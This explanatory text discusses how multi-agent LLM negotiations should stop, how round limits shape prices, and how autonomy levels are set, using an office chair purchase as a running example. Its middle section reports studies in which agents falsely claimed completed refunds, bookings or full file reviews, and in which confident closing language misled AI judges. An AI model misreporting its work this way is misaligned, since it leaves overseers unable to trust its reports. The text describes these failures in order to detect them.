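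This rule can detect a stalemate but cannot show that a deal is impossible. The office would pay up to $150 and the supplier would accept $130, so each could accept the other's last offer, but both are holding out for a better price. The orchestrator cannot see the supplier's limit, so it cannot distinguish this negotiation from one with a supplier who cannot go below $155.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI buyers and sellers bargained over 50 real products. Some negotiations got stuck in long loops in which the buyer kept pressing for a discount after the seller had stated its minimum. The software ended any negotiation that reached 30 rounds and counted it as a rejection. A simple check could have detected these loops much earlier, for instance when the seller repeated the same minimum for the third time.

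### Several stop rules in one policy

SW4RM, a protocol for coordinating agents, combines fixed limits with measures of progress. SW4RM's *Advanced Patterns (v0.5.0)* describes a policy that a central scheduler sends to the agents at the start of a negotiation. The protocol mainly serves agents that revise plans, code or other documents until reviewers approve them, but the office and the supplier could use the same fields for a draft order:

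| Field | What it sets | Possible value for the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| `max_rounds` | rounds in total | 10 |
| `round_timeout_ms` | time for each round | 5 minutes |
| `token_budget_per_round` | tokens for each round | 5,000 |
| `total_token_budget` | tokens for all rounds (optional) | 40,000 |
| `score_threshold` | score a proposal needs for acceptance | 0.8 out of 1 |
| `diff_tolerance` | largest acceptable change between versions | 0.1 out of 1 |
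| `oscillation_limit` | swings in the score before the talks end | 3 |

The score threshold ends a negotiation that has succeeded. The difference tolerance prevents a draft from passing while its terms are still changing a lot. The oscillation limit ends talks in which the proposals alternately get better and worse. Suppose the supplier offers the chairs at $145 with delivery on 5 March, which is too late, and the draft scores 0.6. The supplier then offers delivery on 26 February at $152, which is too expensive but closer to what the office needs, and the draft scores 0.7. If the supplier keeps switching between the two offers, the score goes 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7. A "no change" rule would let these talks continue because the draft changes every round, so the oscillation limit counts the score's reversals instead.

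The software can check whether a proposal has the right form before scoring it. SW4RM requires the software to reject an invalid draft without counting it as a round. This avoids penalizing an agent for a missing bracket, but it also means the round limit won't stop an agent that produces only invalid drafts. The token and time budgets cover that case.

Fixed rules score each proposal first, and the policy may then combine that score with a model's confidence. If the two were simply averaged, a draft that scored 0.6 on the fixed rules would reach the 0.8 threshold when the model was completely confident. The office should therefore make essential terms, such as the delivery date, separate requirements instead of including them in the average.

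SW4RM also recommends storing the changes, the scores and the reason for stopping. The office could use that record to see whether its negotiations usually end because the score keeps swinging or because time runs out, and adjust the relevant field. Another setting can pause the negotiation between rounds or before final acceptance so that a person can step in.

### Recognising finished work

Many toolkits let an agent end a conversation by writing an agreed phrase or calling a special tool. This takes little computation and works well if the agent uses the signal correctly. A signal in ordinary language may be ambiguous. For example, an agent that writes "That could work for us" might be accepting an offer or inviting a better one.

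One solution is to have another model judge whether the conversation is over. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o read the buyer's reply in each round and labelled it "accept", "reject" or "continue". A label of "accept" or "reject" ended the negotiation. GPT-4o separately extracted the latest price, which became the sale price if the buyer had accepted. An error by the judge could produce a deal that the buyer never meant to make. The office and supplier could avoid this by requiring acceptance in a fixed form that repeats the price, quantity and date.

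A handoff is a harder problem because the agent may say it has finished when it has not. *MCAIR* (2026) defines this failure using two yes-or-no judgments: whether the agent completed the task and whether its final report claims it did. If the scheduling agent reports a delivery slot it never booked, the chairs may arrive when nobody can receive them. In the opposite error, the buying agent places an order but does not report it, so the purchase may be duplicated, as can happen when a run is cut off at its limit.

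False reports of completion are common among failed tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents built on eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 616 of them, about one in 16, the agent claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, that the database did not show. These cases made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms.

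In the telecoms tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this may have kept false claims down, but notes that more such settings are needed to isolate the cause. A similar check would be easy to add to the chair order. Before closing the task, the office's software could look up the booking in the lift calendar and check that the supplier's system has the same order number and delivery time.

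Reading the agent's report more carefully is a weaker safeguard. Advani tried five models as judges, with several kinds of instruction, and used AUROC to measure how well each separated false successes from real ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, even when given the full task specification. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to believe the agent had succeeded.

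Simple classifiers based on the frequency of words and short phrases reached 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. On a second set of tasks, in which agents operated personal apps, similar classifiers reached 0.95 using only the sequence of software calls. These classifiers need examples from the same kind of work, and an office that buys chairs twice a year will not have thousands of graded conversations. Checking the order and the booking directly requires no training data.

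Newer agents have the same problem when they review documents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The orchestrator could compare the required files with the log of opened files. This would catch an unread file, but an agent can open a file and still miss what matters in it.

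Judges also struggle to diagnose what went wrong in an exchange. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the MAST failures in recorded runs. Several open-weight models scored between 14 and 38 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. Models like these would be a poor choice as the only way to detect that two agents are stuck.

### Stopping at the right time

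Most evidence on adaptive stopping comes from *multi-agent debate*, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Debate differs from bargaining in that the agents share a goal, but its questions have known answers, so researchers can measure how stopping early affects accuracy.

The obvious rule is to stop when all the agents agree. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that this rule ended debates after an average of 1.36 to 1.81 rounds, depending on the subject, but it also ended some debates on wrong answers that the agents had persuaded one another to accept. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise identifies premature consensus and ignored corrections as sources of failure.

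*From Debate to Decision* also tested a more cautious rule built on *conformal prediction*. The researchers first use questions with known answers to measure how reliable the agents' stated probabilities are. For each new question, the software then keeps every answer it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate, here 5%. It stops when only one answer remains. This rule settled fewer questions than simple agreement but was right more often on those it did settle. The unsettled questions could go to a person.

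The office could use the same idea for completion reports, since it can find out later whether a delivery slot existed and calibrate a detector on past bookings. It couldn't apply the idea directly to prices, because it rarely learns whether a supplier would have conceded another $5.

Another approach treats each round as new evidence. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method also used to monitor clinical trials. The test compares how likely the observations are under two hypotheses and stops once the ratio is high or low enough.

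Suppose a judge reports agreement in 90% of rounds when the agents have settled, and in 30% when they have not. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each report of agreement multiplies it by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each report of disagreement multiplies it by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. With a 5% target for both kinds of error, the test stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 or falls to 1/19. Three reports of agreement in a row bring the ratio to 27, so the debate ends as settled. Two reports of disagreement in a row bring it to 1/49, so the debate ends as unsettled.

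This calculation assumes that each round provides independent evidence. If a judge mistakes politeness for agreement in the first round, it will probably do so again in the second, and three reports may provide little more evidence than one. *Sequential Consensus* addresses only when to stop consulting the judge and takes for granted that the judge works, which is a large assumption given how easily confident language misled the judges in Advani's tests.

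A good result depends on how the final answer is chosen as well as on when the debate stops. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to do both and tested each ability separately on five sets of questions. On StrategyQA, the full system answered 72.0% correctly. When the trained model chose the answer but debates always ran for three rounds, the score was 62.0%. When the trained model ended the debate but a simpler method chose the answer, the score was at most 66.8%. The full system came first or tied for first on all five sets. The debaters used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, so the size of the benefit may differ with stronger agents.

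Negotiating agents can also stop too early by accepting a poor offer. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with a high budget compromised more readily, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. A stalemate detector would not flag these talks because they moved quickly, and a completion detector would correctly report a deal. If the buying agent accepted $149 in its first reply, the office would need another check, such as comparing the price with earlier purchases.

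### What to do when a detector fires

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if loops are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 exchanges are loops, and a detector catches 90% of them but flags 10% of the healthy exchanges. It will flag 45 loops and 95 healthy exchanges, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be wrong. In many settings, ending every flagged exchange would do more harm than good, but pausing each one to check it would do little harm.

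*The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists several milder responses. The software can add a message telling the agent that it seems to be repeating itself, block the repeated action for one step, return to a point saved before the loop began, or give a person the partial results and ask for guidance. Going back is risky once an agent has acted in the outside world, because restoring the buying agent's history does not cancel an order it has already placed.

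Clearing the history can help when old arguments keep an agent stuck. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, tested a team of sales agents on a simulated research executive at a crypto fund. The agents often fell into "polite loops", in which they sent fluent, relevant messages, the executive rejected them, and the agents tried the same approach again in new words. A detector written in ordinary code ended these runs after four turns.

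In a harder version, the executive demanded that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, something their rules forbade. The detector looked for a reply that contained the link even though the previous message had not repeated it. It identified the deadlock in all 15 runs. In five, the software then stopped, and none led to a meeting. In the other ten, it deleted the agents' conversation history and sent a prewritten recovery message, and all ten led to a meeting.

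In five of those ten runs, the software first asked a model to write the recovery message. All five attempts failed a fixed check for required content, although an AI judge had approved four of them, so the software used the prepared message instead. That message's success is weak evidence of how it would work with real customers, because Nakatsu and Wang, who work at companies developing the system, wrote it to satisfy the executive's known rules. They also did not test clearing the history without sending the message, so the experiment cannot show how much each step contributed.

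A real supplier has no published list of phrases that will win agreement, but the office could still restart a stuck negotiation from a short summary: 40 chairs, the last offer from each side and delivery before 1 March. It should take these figures and the $150 ceiling from stored records rather than ask the stuck agent to recall them. Restarts also need a limit. Nakatsu and Wang's system allows one recovery per conversation. Without a limit, the agents could loop, lose their history and loop again, and a detector that relied on the deleted messages would have no record of the earlier loops.

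## How a limit on rounds changes a negotiation

A limit on rounds affects the price as well as the length of a negotiation. An agent deciding whether to refuse an offer has to consider how many chances remain to get a better one and which side will make the last offer. Economists worked out the consequences for idealised bargainers long before language models existed.

### Working back from the last offer

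Suppose the office and the supplier know each other's limits, so both know they are dividing the $20 a chair between $130 and $150. They take turns making offers, and the supplier goes first. Both lose by waiting, so a dollar gained one offer later is worth only 90 cents now. This 0.9 is the *discount factor*, *d*. If they run out of offers without agreeing, neither side gains anything.

With only one offer, the supplier can ask for $150. The office gains nothing by refusing, so it accepts, and the supplier takes the whole $20.

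If two offers are allowed, the office makes the last one and could take the whole $20 in the same way. That $20 would come one offer later, so it is worth $18 to the office now. The supplier therefore has to offer a price of $132 at the start, which gives the office $18 and leaves the supplier $2.

With three offers, the supplier again makes the last one. If the office refuses the first offer, it makes the first of the remaining two and can expect $2, which is worth $1.80 now. The supplier therefore offers the office $1.80 and keeps $18.20.

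The same step works for any number of offers. Let *V*(*n*) be the first proposer's share when *n* offers remain. By refusing, the other side would get *V*(*n* − 1) one offer later, so

*V*(*n*) = 1 − *d* · *V*(*n* − 1), with *V*(1) = 1.

Writing this out gives 1 − *d* + *d*² − … for *n* terms, which adds up to

*V*(*n*) = (1 − (−*d*)ⁿ) / (1 + *d*).

| Offers allowed | Who makes the last offer | Supplier's share | Price per chair |
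|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | supplier | 1.00 | $150.00 |
| 2 | office | 0.10 | $132.00 |
| 3 | supplier | 0.91 | $148.20 |
| 4 | office | 0.18 | $133.62 |
| 9 | supplier | 0.73 | $144.60 |
| 10 | office | 0.34 | $136.86 |
| no limit | nobody | 0.53 | $140.53 |

When the limit is short, the side with the last offer gets nearly everything. In theory, the other side accepts the first offer, so the limit determines the price even though the agents never reach the final round.

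The economist Ingolf Ståhl analysed the version with a fixed number of periods, which *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)* sets out as an exercise. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein showed that the game also has a single solution when the number of periods is unlimited. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the first proposer's share in this theorem as (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂), where *d*₁ is the proposer's discount factor and *d*₂ is the other side's. When the factors are equal, the share is 1/(1 + *d*), which gives the 0.53 in the table. If the office were in a hurry and had a factor of 0.7, the supplier would get 0.81 and the price would rise to $146.22.

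The office may not notice which side its limit favours. Suppose it allows ten messages, and its buying agent uses the first to ask for a price. The supplier's agent then makes its offers in the even-numbered messages, but the buying agent can't accept the one in message 10 because no messages are left. The last offer that can be answered is the office's, in message 9. Messages 2 to 9 therefore contain eight useful offers, which give a theoretical price of $136. An eleventh message would let the buying agent answer the supplier's last offer and would raise the price to $144.60, a difference of $344 on the whole order. A limit counted in round trips always gives the last answerable offer to the side that sent the first message.

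### Where real agents depart from the theory

The derivation assumes that both sides know each other's limits and discount factors, that both reason perfectly, and that the round limit is final. It also assumes that an agent will accept an offer that gains it nothing. A real buying agent might well refuse $150, since it loses nothing by refusing, so a careful supplier would ask a few dollars less. If the office regularly reopens failed talks the next morning, the limit only pauses them, and making the last offer gives an agent much less power.

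Agents also lose less by delaying, because they can exchange offers in seconds, which puts the discount factor per offer (*d*) very close to 1. In theory, this makes the last offer more powerful. With ten offers, the first proposer gets only 5% when *d* = 0.99, compared with 34% when *d* = 0.9.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* distinguishes a firm's real cost of delay from the cost it tells its agent to assume, which can be higher or lower. In the study's negotiations, the discount factors stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the gains that the experimental design produced. An office could therefore tell its agent that it is in no hurry, although the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

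The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, while the theory predicts 1.25 for perfectly rational agents. The most capable models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, but found deals that created more total value.

Opening offers also influence models, which the theory doesn't account for. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), a camera generally sold for more when the seller started at $550 than at $520, and for less when the buyer made the first offer. People show the same *anchoring effect*, in which the first number mentioned pulls later ones towards it. This effect favours the side that speaks first, not the last speaker, whom the theory favours under short limits.

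### Deadlines that only one side knows

The office and the supplier may have different deadlines and keep them private. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) studied software agents that divide a sum of money, can make offers at any moment, and each have a firm deadline that the other cannot see. They proved that in the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent with that deadline concedes everything.

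Suppose the office has to order by 20 February and the supplier has to clear its warehouse by the 25th. If the office offers $140 on the 10th, the supplier can infer that the office cannot wait long, and hold out for more. If the supplier accepts at once, the office learns that it offered too much. The office therefore does better to make no real offer until the 20th, when it has to pay $150. In most cases the discount factor makes no difference, because the split depends entirely on which side has the later deadline.

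Real agents make offers much earlier than this, but the result explains why hiding a deadline can be harmful. A round limit in the office's own software is a private deadline unless the office announces it. The supplier's agent might still be asking $152 in message 10 and plan to come down to $148 in message 12. The talks would then end before the two sides reached a deal they both wanted.

Announcing the limit prevents that mistake, since the supplier also loses the sale if the messages run out. Announcing how urgently the office needs the chairs, however, can weaken its position. Hurkens and Vulkan (2006), in *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining*, modelled traders who know each other's deadlines and found that those with longer deadlines do better. The office would like to disclose the message limit and hide its 1 March deadline, but it can hide the deadline only partly because it has to ask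 for delivery before that date.

An agent can also lose track of which round it is in. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models bargainers with this problem. In one of its equilibria, the proposer repeats a greedy offer in every round and considers a fair one only in the last. The other side sometimes accepts the greedy offer because it cannot tell how much time is left to get a better one. An orchestrator can remove this confusion by putting the number of remaining rounds in every message.

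### A seller agent with published limits

IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has an open design for a software agent that sells advertising space at a price per thousand views. Under this design, called the *Negotiation Protocol*, the agent sorts buyers into four tiers. Each tier has its own limit on rounds and two caps on how far the seller may lower its price. The last two columns below are calculated from those caps, assuming the seller starts at $12.00 and always concedes as much as it can.

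| Buyer's tier | Rounds | Cap per round | Total cap | Round in which the total cap is reached | Seller's lowest asking price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| public | 3 | 3% | 8% | 3 | $11.04 |
| seat | 4 | 4% | 12% | 3 | $10.56 |
| agency | 5 | 5% | 15% | 3 | $10.20 |
| advertiser | 6 | 6% | 20% | 4 | $9.60 |

IAB Tech Lab works through an example with an agency. The seller starts at $12.00 and has an absolute floor of $8.00. The buyer offers $8.50, and the seller drops its price by 60 cents, which is 5% of its starting price, to $11.40. The buyer goes up to $10.00, and the seller drops another 60 cents to $10.80. When the buyer offers $10.50, only 30 cents separate them, and the seller accepts. The negotiation took three of the five rounds and lowered the price by 12.5%.

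If the buyer had held out longer, a third full concession would have brought the seller to $10.20 and used up the 15% total cap. The seller's price could not have dropped in the fourth and fifth rounds, even though it would still have been well above the $8.00 floor. Seeing two rounds left, the buyer's agent might have kept waiting for a discount that the software could not give.

A buyer that knows the caps could make small increases for three rounds and then take $10.20, saving 30 cents compared with the example. Refusing to raise its offer would be riskier, because the seller does not have to concede in every round and gives the buyer's "good faith movement" as its reason for the second concession. The seller's replies also include its total concession so far, so a buyer agent could work out when to stop pushing for a lower price.

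Caps like these can also prevent a good deal. Under the agency terms, the chair supplier's price would fall from $180 to $171, $162 and finally $153. The office would pay no more than $150, so it would leave, although the supplier could have gone down to $130. Under the advertiser terms, the price would reach $147.60 in the third round. A seller that raises its opening price to look tough should therefore check that its total cap still lets it reach a price somebody will pay.

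### How models bargain under a limit

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) compares limits on turns with limits on time. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, playing a manager and a job candidate, negotiated salary, start date and other terms. They reached agreement in 98% to 100% of negotiations with a limit of five to nine turns, but in 4% with a limit of 240 to 360 seconds, stated once at the start.

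The agents had enough messages to reach an agreement. They sent an average of 6.7 under the time limit, and 99% of pairs had agreed within five. When each message also showed the seconds remaining, agreement rose to 32%. The offers were worth almost the same as before, but the agents accepted 4.5% of them instead of 0.6%.

When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown in seconds with a line telling the agents that the deadline was approaching and to act with urgency, even more negotiations ended in a deal. The agents evidently had trouble turning a number of seconds into a decision to settle.

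Other prompts had less predictable effects. Repeating the total time limit in every turn helped two of three models slightly and did not help the third. Telling the agents to estimate the elapsed time raised the agreement rate from 2% to 36% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest but lowered it a little for GPT-5-mini. An office that changes its model would need to test its deadline prompts again.

The time limits were unusually tight because Sehgal and colleagues counted each message as taking as long as a person would need to speak it, at 150 words a minute. When they didn't count speaking time, showing the countdown raised the agreement rate from 1% to 84% under a 30-second limit, but with 120 seconds or more every pair agreed with or without the countdown. All the models are also well behind current ones. The results matter most for short automated exchanges, and much less for an office that gives its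 agent a whole afternoon to negotiate.

The evidence also has a gap for anyone who wants to use urgency as a tool. Both agents in the study received the same information, and the study reports the combined value of the deals to both sides. An office can add a warning only to its own agent's prompt, and that agent might then give in while the supplier's agent waits.

#### Agreement is common, good deals less so

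When the limit is around ten rounds, capable models nearly always reach a deal if one exists. They did so in 98.9% of the negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, usually with most of the ten rounds unused. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a simulated buyer or seller that became readier to accept as the limit approached. Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of the possible deals. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which was much older than the rest. When no price could suit both sides, only one model agreed to a deal, and it did so in 0.17% of cases.

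The models differed far more in how much of the available gain they captured. In the deals they closed, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 70% and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro captured 52%. Buying agents with those results would pay about $136 and $139.50 for the office's chairs. A fixed rule, which gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer, closed 99.9% of deals but captured only 39% of the gain. A high agreement rate is therefore poor evidence that a limit suits the office.

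A negotiator that concedes quickly may still fail to reach an agreement. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations between five models, with a limit of ten rounds. Opening with an ambitious price, conceding in measured steps and continuing to talk went with the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly had the smallest share and the fewest deals. A limit of two or three rounds would leave little room for measured steps, though the study did not vary the limit to test this.

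A stricter format for offers may help a little. The A2A standard lets agents exchange offers but guarantees nothing about the result, as Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) note in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. They compared free conversation with a fixed sequence of offers and replies. With the fixed sequence, both models they tested reached agreement before the limit in 100% of negotiations, compared with about 97% and 93% in free conversation. Each condition had 30 negotiations, so the difference was one deal for one model and two for the other. An earlier count showed a much larger gap, mainly because the software missed some agreements in the free conversations.

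Weaker models have more trouble with impossible deals. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the buyers that got stuck in loops were mostly small models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. A round limit is useful for these agents because they often fail to recognize that they should leave.

#### Concessions near the end

Human negotiators tend to concede more as a deadline approaches, and agreements cluster just before it. Developers often write this behaviour into agents. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the agent's instructions change as the talks go on. From turn 31, the agent is told that this is the final round and that it should accept or make one last counter-offer. Any late concession in such an experiment is therefore partly a result of the prompt.

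Rule-based agents can be even more predictable. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) held a tournament in which shippers and carriers bargained over freight prices for at most 12 turns. On its last turn, one of their agents accepts any offer above its minimum. Carriers moved on even turns, so a shipper that knew this rule could keep its offers at the carrier's minimum through turn 11 and expect the carrier to accept on turn 12. This is the last-offer advantage from the theory, and a developer can remove it by having the agent demand more than its minimum on the final turn.

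The tournament also shows how a time limit can penalise slow hardware. One reasoning model, deepseek-r1:70b, had a trading partner in only 2.5% of cases because its replies repeatedly took more than 90 seconds on the researchers' single workstation. Sehgal and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-5, which spent so long reasoning that it averaged about 2.5 messages per negotiation.

Some agents concede long before any deadline. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people and models bargained over a price between $225,000 and $235,000. When they could exchange only numbers, people typically settled near the middle, while GPT-4.1-mini resisted very little and tended to concede early.

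*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a short limit would protect such an agent from being worn down. In its games, one agent holds some money and another tries to talk it into handing the money over. The holder gave nothing in 47% of games, everything in 11%, and an amount between half and all in only 3%. Gradual pressure would have produced more results in that last range. The first concession was a better guide to the outcome, as holders that began by giving $5 or less went on to give everything in only 4% of games. An office worried about a soft agent should look at its first reply before shortening the talks.

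### When the limit passes without a deal

When the rounds run out, the orchestrator can end the talks, ask for a final offer, call in a mediator or turn to a person. Agents that know which of these will happen will bargain differently from the start.

**Walking away** leaves each side with its best alternative. If the office can buy similar chairs elsewhere for $142, it should pay no more than that, and the range for a deal shrinks from $20 to $12. A supplier that knows about the alternative has a reason to concede before the round limit. The threat to walk away stops working if the office always comes back the next day.

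Agents may need explicit permission to leave. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) told every agent in its contest that it could walk away, so that each negotiation had a natural end with or without a deal. In the turn-limited negotiations of Sehgal and colleagues, five of 500 failed, each because an agent chose its outside alternative before the turns ran out.

**A final offer** lets one side propose terms that the other must accept or refuse. IAB Tech Lab's seller can mark an offer as final to tell the buyer that further haggling is pointless. This also makes the seller the sole proposer, as in the one-offer game, and a seller that expects to have that position has less reason to concede earlier.

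A model that makes the only proposal can waste that position by asking for too much. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only plan to go to a vote, and any of the three could veto it, which left every group with a fallback payoff. In one game, the fallback gave the groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer chose one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative vetoed it, so every group got less than it would have under the requested plan.

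This happened often. With standard information, only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, which is still only about what picking one of the four plans at random would achieve. Proposing the requested plan would have put a good deal to the vote in all 60 games. Ali used one model and a short list of known payoffs, so the rates may not carry over to price talks. But the remedy is easy to copy. Before the supplier's agent makes its final offer, its software can have it compare that offer with the last thing the office asked for.

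**A mediator** could be a third agent or a simple rule. Splitting the difference is the most obvious rule, but it rewards agents that refuse to concede. If the last offers are $140 and $152, the price becomes $146. If the office had stayed at $130, the price would have been $141, so its $10 concession cost it $5. Agents that expect this rule do best to concede nothing before the limit.

A mediator that has to choose one of the two last offers creates the opposite incentive. If it picks whichever is closer to $144, the average price of recent orders, it will choose the office's $140 over the supplier's $152. An agent that holds an extreme position risks having the other side's offer chosen, so both agents have a reason to move towards a fair price. This works only if the reference price is sound, and each side still needs the right to refuse a result beyond its own limit.

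The agents could instead tell the mediator their true limits in confidence, and it could set a price whenever the limits overlap. But the office would gain by reporting $140 instead of $150, and the supplier by reporting $145 instead of $130. If both did so, the mediator would find no overlap. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no voluntary scheme without a subsidy can make honesty the best policy and still secure every worthwhile deal.

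A person can quickly settle a small gap between the two sides, but expecting a person to step in also changes how the agents bargain. If the supplier's agent expects a busy purchasing manager to approve $152 just to finish the job, it has no reason to come down to $148 beforehand. The office can reduce this incentive to hold out by giving the manager the same price ceiling as its own agent, or by sometimes letting the talks fail. Involving a person adds delay, but a person can change what the two sides are bargaining over, for instance by ordering 25 chairs instead of 40 because the office already has some in the basement.

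## Setting an autonomy level for each agent

An agent's autonomy level determines when it must check with a person. The office's buying agent might show the purchasing manager every message before sending it, ask only before placing the order, or never ask. This setting determines whether anyone gets the chance to remember the 15 chairs in the basement.

Engineers ranked such settings long before language models existed. In a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a well-known ten-level scale. At the bottom, the human does the whole job. In the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the top, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell the human afterwards. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating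 the risk of a company's own agents, traces the development from this scale to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. Between the two, Parasuraman and colleagues refined the ten levels into a model that also separates types of automation, so that a system can gather information freely and still leave decisions to a person.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user. Applied to the chairs, they look like this:

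| Level | User's role | What the buying agent does alone | What the purchasing manager controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | suggests wording and summarises replies when asked | plans the purchase and approves every message |
| 2 | collaborator | does its share of the work, such as comparing catalogues | edits the plan, divides the work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | consultant | plans and runs the negotiation, asking for advice on the way | answers questions, pauses the agent and requests changes |
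| 4 | approver | negotiates and makes the minor choices | approves or rejects the order, and supplies passwords |
| 5 | observer | buys the chairs and works around any obstacle | reads the log and can shut the agent off |

The manager loses direct control when an agent moves from level 2 to level 3. As a collaborator at level 2, the manager can type the next offer to the supplier, but as a consultant at level 3, the manager may only be able to tell the agent what to change and wait for it to try again.

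Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. At level 3, the buying agent might ask what matters most about the purchase, and the manager might mention the chairs in the basement. At level 4, the agent presents a finished order for 40 chairs at $145 and asks for a yes or no. The manager may still remember the chairs in the basement, but the question doesn't prompt them to. At level 5, the agent asks nothing, and the only control left is an emergency stop.

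Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and for people who want to learn a skill. They consider level 4 suitable for tasks with many small decisions, where a mistake does little harm. They are wary of level 5 because simple errors can compound over many steps, but they accept it in a closed test environment, or where human involvement would demonstrably make the result worse.

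### Autonomy and capability

A developer can set the same agent to any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy depends on how the developer designs the agent, so a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act intentionally, which an agent's tools can widen or restrict. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

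Other scales tie autonomy to ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which more capable models make higher levels of autonomy possible. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes a middle position, rating what an agent can do on one scale and what it may do on another. The capability rating informs the permission rating but doesn't determine it, so the office could give its agent the top mark for capability and still require approval for every order.

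Data from Claude Code suggest that an agent's autonomy depends a good deal on its users' choices. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how users supervise this coding agent, which by default asks them to approve each action. Newer users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that model capability was probably not the only cause.

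A better model can let an agent do more on its own at the same autonomy level. An agent at level 4 turns to its user when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve. If a purchase involves ten obstacles, such as a missing catalogue number or an unclear delivery charge, an agent that can resolve six will ask its user four questions, while one that can resolve nine will ask only one. Anthropic's figures for its own staff fit this pattern. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have trusted Claude Code more, or it may have needed less help.

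The objection does not refute the design claim, but it affects how an office should write its settings. A rule such as "ask when you are stuck" produces fewer questions as models improve, whereas "ask before any order" produces one question per order however capable the model is, provided that software outside the agent enforces it.

### When the user is another agent

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or an AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent. The chatbot is that agent's user. In the office, the manager is the buying agent's user, and the buying agent is the scheduling agent's user.

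An unsupervised agent can therefore end up supervising another. Suppose the scheduling agent is at level 4 and the buying agent at level 5, and the supplier again asks for its $2 Tuesday surcharge. The scheduling agent stops and asks its user, the buying agent, for approval, as its level requires. The buying agent approves, and the office pays $80 more without any person having seen the request.

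The definition fits negotiations poorly. The buying agent makes the first request to the supplier's agent, so the definition, read literally, also makes the buying agent a user of the supplier's agent. But no supplier would want its agent to ask the customer to approve a discount. An autonomy setting should name the principal, or a person acting for the principal, as the one who answers the agent's questions.

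An approver can also be separate software. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews each tool call before it runs, so users can leave long tasks running without skipping all checks. Unlike the buying agent, the classifier has no purchase to complete, but it can also miss a bad action.

### Four rules for combining levels

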